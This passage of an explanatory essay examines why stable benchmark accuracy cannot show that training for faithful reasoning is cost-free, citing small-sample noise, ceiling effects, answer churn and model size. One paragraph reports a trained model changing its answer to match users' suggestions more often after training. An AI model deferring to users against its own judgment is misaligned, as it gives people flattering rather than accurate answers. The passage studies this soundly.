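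That set contains only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Repeating the evaluation of the same model changed its score by up to 15 points, and running it on different hardware changed the score by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten repetitions for benchmarks this small. Repeating an evaluation reduces the noise in one model's score, but it doesn't measure how much the score would change if the model were trained again.

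Two other models improved on the 2024 problems but not significantly on the 2025 set. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign that the training methods were too closely fitted to the older problems. All these models were trained for accuracy, but a faithfulness method could appear not to reduce accuracy for the same reasons.

Because of ceiling effects, the same method can also gain accuracy on a hard benchmark and lose it on an easy one, where there are fewer wrong answers to fix. Adding easy questions doesn't make the test more sensitive either. Kübler and colleagues found they could remove nearly half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and keep most of the questions whose answers changed.

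### What unchanged accuracy cannot show

Unchanged accuracy is no evidence that reasoning became more faithful. On the murder mysteries, the untrained, correctness-only and REMUL versions of Qwen3 scored 65.8%, 65.4% and 65.8%. They acknowledged 76.4%, 72.8% and 79.5% of the hints that changed their answers. Each acknowledgement rate comes from only about 140 cases, so even the largest gap could be chance, but a real gap of any size would not have shown up in the accuracy scores. Similarly, Kim and Lee's translator copied 99.8% of its solver's answers, so it kept the solver's accuracy regardless of how well it explained them.

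Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that a test of ordinary questions cannot detect. REMUL reports that the trained Qwen3 model changed its answer to match a user's suggestion in 41.8% of cases, up from 38.6% before training. This increase complicates the faithfulness result, since a model may acknowledge users' suggestions more often partly because it defers to them more.

A model's total accuracy can also stay the same while the questions it answers correctly change. In the Iranian exam study, up to a fifth of the answers changed between languages, but the changes roughly balanced out, so the totals were almost the same. A medical assistant, for example, becomes more dangerous if it replaces spelling mistakes with the same number of dosage mistakes, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

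Some of those changes would have happened without any intervention, because a model can answer differently when asked the same question again. Researchers can measure this by running the baseline twice and counting the answers that switch between right and wrong. If 8% of answers switch between two baseline runs and 10% switch between the baseline and the enforced model, enforcement probably explains only a small part of the 10%.

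Unchanged accuracy in one model is also weak evidence about larger or stronger ones. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, one reinforcement learning method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH500, a set of maths problems. OpenRS training barely changed another model of the same size, which scored 84.9% before and 85.1% after. The training methods differed, but the second model had also already learned from the reasoning of a much stronger one. The effect of enforcing faithful reasoning could depend on the starting model in the same way.

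Testing on more questions cannot show whether any loss of accuracy grows with model size. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A large, varied benchmark can support a claim about that wider population, but only for the models tested. The models trained with REMUL and CoT Gradient had at most about 14 billion parameters. To find out whether larger models lose more accuracy, researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes, with a new correctness-only baseline for each.
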